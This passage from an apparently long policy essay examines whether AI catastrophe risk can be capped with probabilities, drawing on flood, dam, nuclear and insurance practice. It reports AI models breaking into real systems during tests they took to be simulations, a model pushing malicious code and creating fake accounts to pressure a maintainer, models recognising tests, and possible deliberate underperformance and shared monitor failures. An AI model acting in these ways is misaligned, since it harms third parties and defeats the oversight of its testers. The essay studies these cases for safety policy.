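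In another review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by the same model was "very low but not negligible". It considered several parts of Anthropic's case weak and said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

Six weeks without a catastrophe would rule out only a rate above about 26 a year, by the rule of three. That period provides better evidence about smaller incidents, which should be more common if a model is dangerous, but it still provides little evidence about whether the model meets a limit such as 1 in 10,000 a year. Reviewers like METR can find gaps in a developer's argument but can't check a probability the developer hasn't stated.

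### What insurers can estimate

Insurers are another possible source of estimates. They lose money if their prices are too low and lose customers if their prices are too high, so they have a reason to estimate the risk accurately. But they only need to estimate the losses they might have to pay.

An AI outage is one of the easier cases to estimate. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, and 3,000 of them depend on the same AI provider and would each lose $20,000 per day without it. The policy covers losses after the first 12 hours. The insurer can draw an exceedance curve using invented probabilities.

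| Length of outage | Yearly chance of one at least this long | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 in 10 | $30 million |
| 3 days | 1 in 50 | $150 million |
| 10 days | 1 in 200 | $570 million |

Provider logs could help the insurer estimate the chance of a one-day outage. But ten years of logs would support estimates only up to about the 20-year outage by hydrologists' rule of thumb, and the providers' systems change much faster than rivers do. To estimate the chance of a ten-day outage, the insurer would need to model what could cause one, such as an attack or a faulty update, and how long repairs would take.

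The size of the loss is also uncertain, even after the event. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CyberCube, a firm that models cyber losses for insurers, afterwards estimated the insured cost at between $400 million and $1.5 billion.

Errors by AI systems are harder to insure when many customers use the same model. Suppose 1,000 insured companies each have a 1% chance per year of a $100,000 claim. The average loss is $1 million a year. If the errors are independent, the insurer gets about ten claims in a typical year, and its 1-in-200-year loss is about $2 million. If all the companies use the same model and one flaw affects them all at once, the average is still $1 million, but the 1-in-200-year loss is $100 million. The insurer could use individual claims to estimate how often errors occur, but it would also need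 to know which customers share a model.

Insurers can also refuse to cover the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An exclusion may mean that an insurer expects large losses, or only that it can't estimate them. Exclusions also leave less data for later estimates, since insurers keep poorer records of losses they don't pay for.

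Insurers have little reason to study losses above their policy limits. The price of a policy that pays at most $100 million depends on how often losses approach or exceed that amount, but not on whether the worst losses would reach $1 billion or $1 trillion. A low premium is therefore weak evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely.

Catastrophe bonds could provide a public price for larger losses. Investors in these bonds earn high interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Insurers have used them for hurricanes since the 1990s and for cyberattacks since 2023. Some people have proposed an AI catastrophe bond, which might pay out if an AI incident caused more than $1 billion in damage. If investors demanded 6% a year above the safe interest rate, and usually wanted twice their expected loss, the price would imply about a 3% chance of such an incident each year.

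The bond's price would be much less informative about rarer events. The expected loss is 0.01% a year for a 1 in 10,000 chance and 0.001% for a 1 in 100,000 chance. Investors would probably demand more than either just for holding an unusual bond, so the price would hardly differ between the two. A bond's price could not measure the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the payout.

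Some AI losses could therefore have a return period that is accurate enough to use, while others could not.

| Type of loss | Main evidence | Could it have a usable return period? |
|---|---|---|
| Outage at an AI provider | Logs and claims | Yes, for outages of a few days at most |
| The same error at many companies | Claims and records of who uses which model | Yes for common errors, but only roughly for rare ones that affect everyone |
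| Large cyberattack with AI help | Crime figures and expert estimates | Only roughly, perhaps within a factor of ten or more |
| Pandemic caused with AI help | Trials of single steps and expert estimates | No |
| Loss of control over AI | Incidents during tests and expert estimates | No |

Experts can still estimate the last two numerically, but they can't use any existing record to check whether their estimates are wrong by a factor of ten or a thousand.

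### Counting near misses

When disasters are too rare to count, engineers can study events that might have led to one. In 2026 several AI models attacked real computer systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that the systems were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

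In another test, run by the UK AI Security Institute in July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted.

These incidents show that some steps towards a catastrophe can happen. An analyst can no longer treat as negligible the chance that a model will attack an outside system without permission, or that a test environment will be connected to the internet by mistake. But to estimate the yearly probability of a catastrophe, the analyst also needs to know the number of opportunities for such an incident and the chance that an incident would become a disaster.

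Suppose the four break-ins happened in 2,000 test runs that were connected to the internet by mistake. The rate would be 1 in 500 runs, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 1,800 to 1 in 200. If there were only 20 such runs, the rate would be 1 in 5. Estimating the rate therefore requires the number of runs as well as the number of incidents. The number of reported incidents also depends on how hard companies look for them. In October, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions on real websites after investigating its tests and internal use. A rise in reported incidents could mean that models had become more dangerous or that companies were searching more carefully.

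Repeating an incident under controlled conditions gives a more useful rate because researchers know how many times they ran the scenario, so they can compare models and test safeguards. When the UK institute replayed its scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested, so the lower rate may not carry over to real use.

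The chance that an incident would become a disaster is harder to estimate. The NRC has analysed near misses at American nuclear reactors since 1979. For each one, analysts use a model of the plant to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. Adding up these chances and dividing by the total years of reactor operation gives a rough accident rate. If three near misses in 100 reactor-years had chances of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000 of damaging the reactor core, the estimated rate would be about 1 in 77,000 per reactor-year.

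AI researchers have no comparable model of how a break-in would lead to a catastrophe. With six break-ins a year, the yearly risk of catastrophe would be about 1 in 170 if each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming one, and about 1 in 170,000 if the chance were 1 in a million. The absence of a catastrophe so far does not narrow this range, because even ten break-ins without one would be compatible with a chance as high as 26% per break-in.

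A shared incident database would at least make the count of incidents more accurate. Jackson and colleagues report that near misses are poorly documented, and that public records of software flaws usually don't show whether AI played a part. Workshop participants suggested an independent body modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which receives reports that airlines were reluctant to give directly to their regulator. They also proposed legal protection for companies that report in good faith. To help estimate risk, each report would need to include the number of similar tests that went normally, what the model was allowed to do, which safeguards failed and what stopped the incident.

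## Where the comparison with AI breaks, and the replies

Better incident reports would ease the shortage of data, but AI also differs from floods and storms in ways that more data would not change. At the AI Action Summit in 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, held a session on risk thresholds that included people from the nuclear and aviation industries. The OECD's summary gives the participants' main caution under the heading "Beware the analogy". They pointed out that advanced AI systems are new, keep changing, have few recorded incidents, and have so many uses that their risks are hard to estimate. Some participants replied that nuclear power was still new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. However, some of the other differences will remain after AI is no longer new.

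### Attackers adapt and water does not

Unlike a flood, someone who wants to misuse an AI model searches for weaknesses and changes plan when a defence improves. Suppose attackers can choose between two ways of making a weapon, with a 30% and a 25% chance of success, and they all choose the first. If a safeguard blocked that route, they would switch to the other, and their chance of success would fall only to 25%. An event tree based on their past choices would put all the probability on the first route, so it would wrongly show the risk falling to zero.

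In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security made the mistake of treating terrorists' choices as random events when it assessed the risk of attacks with 28 biological agents. It asked experts how likely terrorists were to make each choice and put the answers into an event tree. The National Research Council reviewed the work and called this a fundamental problem. Treating events as random suits natural disasters, but the probability that a terrorist chooses a particular attack should be a result of the analysis, not an input. In an earlier interim report, the National Academies had warned that event trees were not developed to model intelligent adversaries. Brown and Cox (2011) reached a similar conclusion in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, because terrorists gather information and compare their options before they act.

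These critics accepted the use of probability. The council wrote that probability theory suited the task and that no alternative was needed. It wanted analysts to model an attacker who watches the defences and then picks the best remaining option. In the example above, that method gives the correct 25%, but it doesn't show how many people will attempt an attack.

Insurers have had to face that question when pricing terrorism cover. Before 11 September 2001, most American business policies covered terrorism because they did not exclude it. The 1993 World Trade Center bombing had cost insurers $510 million. The 2001 attacks cost them $32.5 billion, according to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2006), a report to Congress. Reinsurers withdrew, and insurers began to exclude terrorism wherever state law allowed it. Hillman (2002), in *Terrorism Insurance*,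 told Congress that both insurers and reinsurers had decided terrorism was "not an insurable risk at this time".

Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which made the government the backstop for terrorism insurance. One of its reasons, listed in the U.S. Treasury's *TRIA Consolidated Statute*, was that financial companies lacked the information to make "statistically valid estimates" of the probability and cost of future attacks. Congress also feared that construction projects would stall without insurance.

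U.S. law requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover, at prices they choose, and the government pays part of the largest losses. The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) sets out the terms for 2025. An insurer first pays losses of up to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the types of insurance covered. The government then pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $700 million in losses would pay $300 million, and the government would pay $400 million. The government pays nothing unless the whole industry loses more than $200 million, and the combined liability of government and insurers is capped at $100 billion a year.

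By 2006, modellers were good at estimating the damage from a given attack, such as a five-ton bomb at a particular address. Insurers drew circles on maps to find places where they had insured too much property close together. In a survey of 155 insurers, 53% used models that took the attack as given. Only 19% used models that also estimated how likely an attack was. Those models drew on game theory and the opinions of people with intelligence backgrounds, and some regulators challenged prices based on them.

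Attack frequency is still the weak point. The NAIC says terrorism's frequency, severity, location and form are inherently difficult to predict. The Treasury concluded in 2026 that private insurers still could not absorb the exposure. The programme expires at the end of 2027, and bills before Congress would extend it to 2034.

Yet insurers do sell terrorism cover, and they earned about $64 billion in premiums from it between 2003 and 2025, or $2.8 billion a year. A market can therefore work without a reliable estimate of how often attacks will happen, if someone else takes the worst losses. The working group thought that subsidised government cover was reducing demand for private reinsurance, so the programme's long life does not prove that private companies could never price the risk. But most insurers refused to cover chemical, nuclear, biological and radiological attacks, even with the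 government behind them. These attacks are the closest match to the AI dangers that developers worry about most, and reinsurance for them was still limited in 2026.

A single yearly figure for AI misuse would be weak because it depends on how many people try. Regulators could instead limit the chance that a determined attacker succeeds, much as the Dutch limit how often a storm surge barrier may fail per attempt to close it. Testers would need to be free to look for the weakest route. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, warn that against an opponent who exploits rare gaps, covering 99% of possible attacks can mean stopping only 1% of actual ones. The essay is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, though the views in the series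 are the authors' own.

### Developers create the hazard

An AI company makes the model that poses the risk, whereas dike builders don't cause the storms they protect against. The company also earns money by making the model more capable, and can replace it within months.

Like AI developers, dam owners profit from a danger they have created, and regulators hold dam owners responsible for it. Both can reduce the danger at its source, since an owner can lower a reservoir and a developer can delay a release, whereas flood engineers can't postpone a storm. The comparison fails once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, because the developer can't recall the copies.

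Even flood engineers change the risk they are trying to control. A levee makes the land behind it look safe, so people build there, and the next flood to get through does more damage. Geographers call this the levee effect. The table shows an invented town that grows sixfold after it builds a levee.

| | Before the levee | Levee, same town | Levee, larger town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a flood | 1 in 50 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
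| Damage from a flood | $100 million | $100 million | $600 million |
| Average damage per year | $2 million | $0.5 million | $3 million |

The levee makes floods four times rarer, but the town is now larger, and its average loss is higher than it was before the levee. When a flood does come, the disaster is also far worse. The levee may still have been worthwhile, because the town gained the use of the land.

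AI safeguards could have a similar effect. Suppose a new safeguard cuts the chance of serious harm per use to a quarter of what it was, and the company therefore offers the model to ten times as many people. Total expected harm would be 2.5 times as high. A limit on total risk would cover this increase even if the safeguard met its own standard. Reclamation's practice of repairing dams until their risk is a tenth of its guideline leaves room for this kind of growth.

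A harder problem is that engineers can map where the water from a broken dam would go, but nobody has thought of all the uses of a general-purpose AI model. Some critics compare AI to electricity and argue that AI developers can't be responsible for everything people do with their models. Koessler and colleagues accept the concern and reply that regulators would have to specify which effects count. They think the case for including a disaster is strongest when a single event does great harm and no other company comes between the developer and the harm.

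That makes a limit workable, but narrower than a dam's. It would cover only the listed harms, so a developer could meet it while its model caused some other harm. Developers also change their models faster than dams change, though expiry dates and reviews triggered by new releases would deal with much of this difference.

### Failures that happen everywhere at once

A reinsurer can cover floods in the Netherlands and earthquakes in Japan because the two rarely coincide. A flaw in a widely used AI model could cause trouble in both countries on the same day.

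Floods are less local than this contrast suggests. The storm of 1953 broke Dutch dikes in 67 places, and the water from Edenville Dam destroyed the dam below it. Engineers therefore estimate shared causes of failure separately. Suppose a dam has two floodgates, and each fails to open 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both gates fail 1 time in 10,000. But if 5% of failures have a cause that disables every gate, such as a power cut, both fail about 1 time in 1,700:

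0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² = 0.00059

A third gate of the same kind would reduce this only to 1 in 2,000, compared with 1 in a million if the gates failed independently. A hand crank that works without electricity would help much more than another electric gate.

The same arithmetic applies to AI safeguards. If a company uses one model to monitor another and both had similar training, an input that misleads the first may also mislead the second. Adding more monitors of the same kind would do little to reduce that risk. A regulator could require developers to estimate how much of the risk comes from failures that the safeguards share, and to include at least one safeguard that works differently, such as a limit on which computers the model can reach.

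After 2001, insurers controlled shared losses by limiting how much they covered inside a circle on a map. Customers of the same software company may be thousands of miles apart, so an insurer has to group them by the technology they use. Modellers have begun to do this for cyberattacks. The U.S. Treasury modelled a ransomware attack on a computer operating system across the policies of 61 insurers. It estimated a return period of between 50 and 100 years for losses of $200 million, the level at which government help begins. Business interruption accounted for 53% of the modelled losses.

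The government would help only if it certified an attack as terrorism, which the law defines as an attempt to coerce the public or influence the government. An accidental failure of an AI model would not qualify, however many companies it affected. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that private reinsurance cannot overcome the limits on cyber insurance and calls for a separate federal cyber insurance programme. FDD is advocating a policy, but its argument is consistent with the history of terrorism insurance, where private companies would cover a shared catastrophe only up to a point.

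The comparison with insurance holds for money losses, provided insurers count failures that hit many policyholders at once and hold far more capital against them, but it fails for a worldwide disaster. Insurance works because people who escape a disaster help to pay for those who don't, and a government backstop adds taxpayers to those who pay. Nobody would be able to pay if an AI failure crippled every large economy at the same time.

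### Losses that nobody can make good

Collman and colleagues observe that most human projects have limits on how badly they can go. A bridge collapse, for example, will not kill a billion people. They argue that AI developers don't know what limits apply to their work, and that the worst case is human extinction.

Averages make little sense for a loss that nobody survives. Suppose a technology makes the world 5% richer each year but also has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Expected wealth grows by about 4% a year (1.05 × 0.99 = 1.0395), and after 300 years it is more than 100,000 times what it was at the start. But the chance that anyone is still alive is 4.9%. The average is high because a few enormously rich futures outweigh the many in which everyone is dead. Averages make more sense for dikes, because the Netherlands can drain a flooded polder and carry on, so over centuries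 its actual losses come close to the average.

The phrase "once in 10,000 years" also makes no sense for extinction, which can happen only once, but the yearly probability behind it still has a clear meaning. A constant chance of 1 in a million a year is a 1 in 10,000 chance over a century, whether or not the event could recur. Rootzén and Katz's design-life measure likewise depends only on the chance of a first failure.

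Flood and dam standards also account for losses that money can't repair. The Dutch limit on individual risk, for example, caps each resident's yearly chance of dying in a flood, even where a cost-benefit analysis would allow a higher one. A limit on the chance of extinction could work the same way, without putting a price on humanity.

Arthur Compton may once have set such a limit. According to MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, written by a former risk assessor at ExxonMobil, Compton decided before his colleagues had calculated the risk that he would leave the atomic bomb project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. In Tegmark's version of the story, the number came from the calculation and is about a ninth as large. The anecdote therefore supports choosing a limit in advance better than it supports any particular number. Compton's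 colleagues also understood the physics well enough to calculate the risk, which AI developers cannot yet do.

The Dutch rethought their dikes after the 1953 flood, Reclamation used the Teton Dam failure to help choose its guideline, and insurers adopted catastrophe models after Hurricane Andrew. Nobody could revise a limit on extinction risk after an extinction, so it would have to be strict enough the first time. That is a reason to set the limit with a wide margin and to treat the far end of the exceedance curve separately. Most AI losses would be less extreme. A country could recover from a $10 billion cyberattack, for example, and insurers and regulators could use it to correct their estimates.

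### Tests that a model can recognise

Unlike a river, an AI model may behave differently when someone is measuring it, and the evidence for this grew during 2025 and 2026. Developers and outside testers reported that models' written reasoning during safety tests increasingly included remarks that the situation looked like a test. In some experiments, when researchers suppressed this recognition by altering a model's internal activity, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

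Mistakes in the other direction can be dangerous too, as the Claude models' break-ins during supposed simulations showed.

None of this shows that models routinely hide dangerous abilities. A remark about being tested doesn't prove that the model would have acted differently otherwise. Collman and colleagues argue that highly capable models will probably be able to underperform on tests deliberately, and that testers may have only a short period in which to detect a given ability. These are predictions, and they don't measure how often models underperform deliberately.

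Engineers have long had to deal with failures that are invisible in normal operation. MIRI gives the example of a flat spare tyre, which a driver may not discover until another tyre bursts. Regular testing keeps such faults from lasting long. Suppose a dam's floodgate has a 1 in 50 chance each year of seizing up, and nobody would notice until they tried to open it. If the crew tests it once a year and repairs any fault, it will be out of order about 1% of the time. If they test it every ten years, that rises to about 9%.

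This remedy works only if the test reveals the fault. If the yearly test could detect only half of the ways the gate can seize up, the other faults would accumulate, and after ten years there would be about a 10% chance that the gate had one. More frequent tests of the same kind would not find them. With AI, testing can make matters worse, because developers who train a model until it passes a test for deception may produce one that is better at recognising the test rather than one that is honest.

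A clean test record is also weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model does nothing harmful in 1,000 tests. By the rule of three, the chance of harm in similar situations is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If the model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 100 are informative, and the upper bound rises to 3%. If it recognises 99%, only ten are informative, and the bound is 26%. A developer that doesn't know what share of the tests the model recognises can't tell which bound applies.

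Dam owners supplement inspections with instruments inside the dam that measure water pressure and movement all year. An AI developer can similarly monitor what its models do in real use and study their internal workings. American insurers can't keep a special catastrophe model for inspection, because they must use the same modelling to manage their own risks. AI developers could draw more of their test cases from real use, which would make tests harder to tell apart from ordinary work.

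Such measures help most with common misbehaviour, which will eventually show up in ordinary use. They help least with actions a model would take only in rare, very high-stakes situations, because monitoring would hardly ever observe such a situation and the model might recognise a staged one as a test. Flood and dam standards have no equivalent problem. Until researchers can measure how often models recognise tests, regulators should treat a clean test record as weaker evidence than the number of tests suggests, especially for the most capable models.

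### The incentive to estimate low

A company that may release a model only if its risk is below 1 in 10,000 has an incentive to estimate the risk as lower than that. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that the agency's engineers gave figures closer to 1 in 100. Two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster.

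An estimate can come out too low without anyone lying. If a company commissions five honest studies, each typically wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and relies on the lowest, that estimate will on average be less than a third of the true risk. Small adjustments also compound. If an analyst cuts the probability of each of five steps in an event tree by 20%, the result falls by two-thirds (0.8⁵ = 0.33).

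Koessler and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest several remedies. Regulators could check the estimates themselves or require companies to use more assessors, including outsiders. Different people could also estimate each step. For a biological attack, one group might estimate the chance that an attacker forms a workable plan, and another the chance that the attacker obtains the agent. An assessor who sees only one step can't tell what estimate would bring the total below the limit, though one who works for the company may still lean towards low figures.

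Dam safety relies heavily on outside review. Reclamation asks an independent group to examine both the risk analysis and the argument based on it. Independence protects against a motive to reach a low figure, but reviewers can still lack the relevant expertise. At Oroville, reviewers had considered both of the failures that later occurred and dismissed them, partly because none of the reviewers was a spillway specialist.

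Insurance supervisors have stronger tools. American supervisors require an insurer that uses its own catastrophe model to compare that model with an approved one. Because many insurers use the same few models, a supervisor can also spot a company whose figures are unusually low. European supervisors can back their checks by demanding capital and threatening closure. Insurers also lose money if they underestimate their claims, whereas AI developers lose money by underestimating harm only to the extent that they have to pay for it.

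AI developers face weaker checks. Outside reviewers such as METR can criticise a risk assessment but can't stop a release, and there is no approved model of AI risk for comparing companies' estimates. Companies know what their systems can do and how people use them, while governments have secret intelligence about possible attackers and weak points in society. A sound estimate would need both kinds of information, so a regulator would have to take part in the analysis as well as check the result.

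Collman and colleagues think competition gives AI companies a strong reason to avoid honest assessments. They reviewed frameworks published up to March 2025 and found that none stated how much risk the company would accept after safeguards. They suspect that an honest figure would be high enough to scare off investors and invite regulation. They infer this motive without documenting it, and a company could also omit the figure because it has no reliable way to calculate one.

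Without numbers, a company would have just as much incentive to decide that a model falls short of a capability threshold, or that a risk is "low". An explicit estimate at least gives critics something to examine. In response to the worry that people would attack the numbers, Collman and colleagues say that this is partly the purpose. But a limit would be of little use if companies enforced it themselves using their own estimates. Having independent assessors whom the company can't choose or dismiss matters more than whether the limit is expressed as a probability.

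### Who may choose the limit

NASA's limit for the chance of killing the crew on a single mission is 1 in 270, according to MIRI. Astronauts know the danger and choose to go, but most of the people an AI catastrophe could kill have made no such choice. If a company announced that it accepted a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of disaster and then met that limit, it could look as though the public had approved a risk that the company had imposed.

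*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), a paper mainly about military uses of AI, argues that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over decisions that belong to democratic institutions. It contrasts this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr believed that in a democracy, technical experts should measure risks and society should decide which ones to accept. Participants in the OECD's session made the related point that every threshold involves value judgements, and that stating it as a probability can conceal them.

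Starr himself went beyond measurement when he recommended an upper limit for nuclear power, an annual risk of death of about 1 in 10,000 per person, which he considered comparable to the everyday risks people normally accept. Khlaaf and Myers West also write that broad democratic deliberation largely determined American safety thresholds, but the history of flood and dam standards is more mixed. Federal agencies had settled on the 100-year flood before Congress affirmed it in 1974, and Reclamation wrote its own guideline for dams. Even so, public bodies adopted these limits, and voters or legislators could change them, but they have no such control over a limit in a company's policy.

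The strongest reply is that companies are already choosing limits without announcing them. Koessler and colleagues point out that whenever a company releases a model, it accepts some level of risk on behalf of others. MIRI's former risk assessor knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of the risk left after its safeguards. The assessor acknowledges that most companies in other industries also keep such figures private, but argues that a company that may be endangering everyone owes the public an explanation. When a company doesn't announce its limit, the public still has no say in the decision and finds it harder to see and challenge.

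These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a company can publish an estimate without claiming the right to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Dutch engineers, for example, calculate the chance of a flood, but the law sets how high that chance may be. Koessler and colleagues want companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds now, but they consider regulators the most legitimate people to define them. They suggest consulting the public, as the American nuclear regulator did for its safety goals, and note that some rules give vulnerable groups extra protection. American oil and gas sites, for example, must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

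The Dutch parliament represents nearly everyone who lives behind the country's dikes, so the people at risk from floods have a say in the safety standard and pay for it. An AI catastrophe could kill people in countries that have no influence over the developer and receive few of the benefits of its AI. A limit set in American or European law would be more legitimate than one a company set for itself, but most of the people exposed to the risk would still have no say in the limit.
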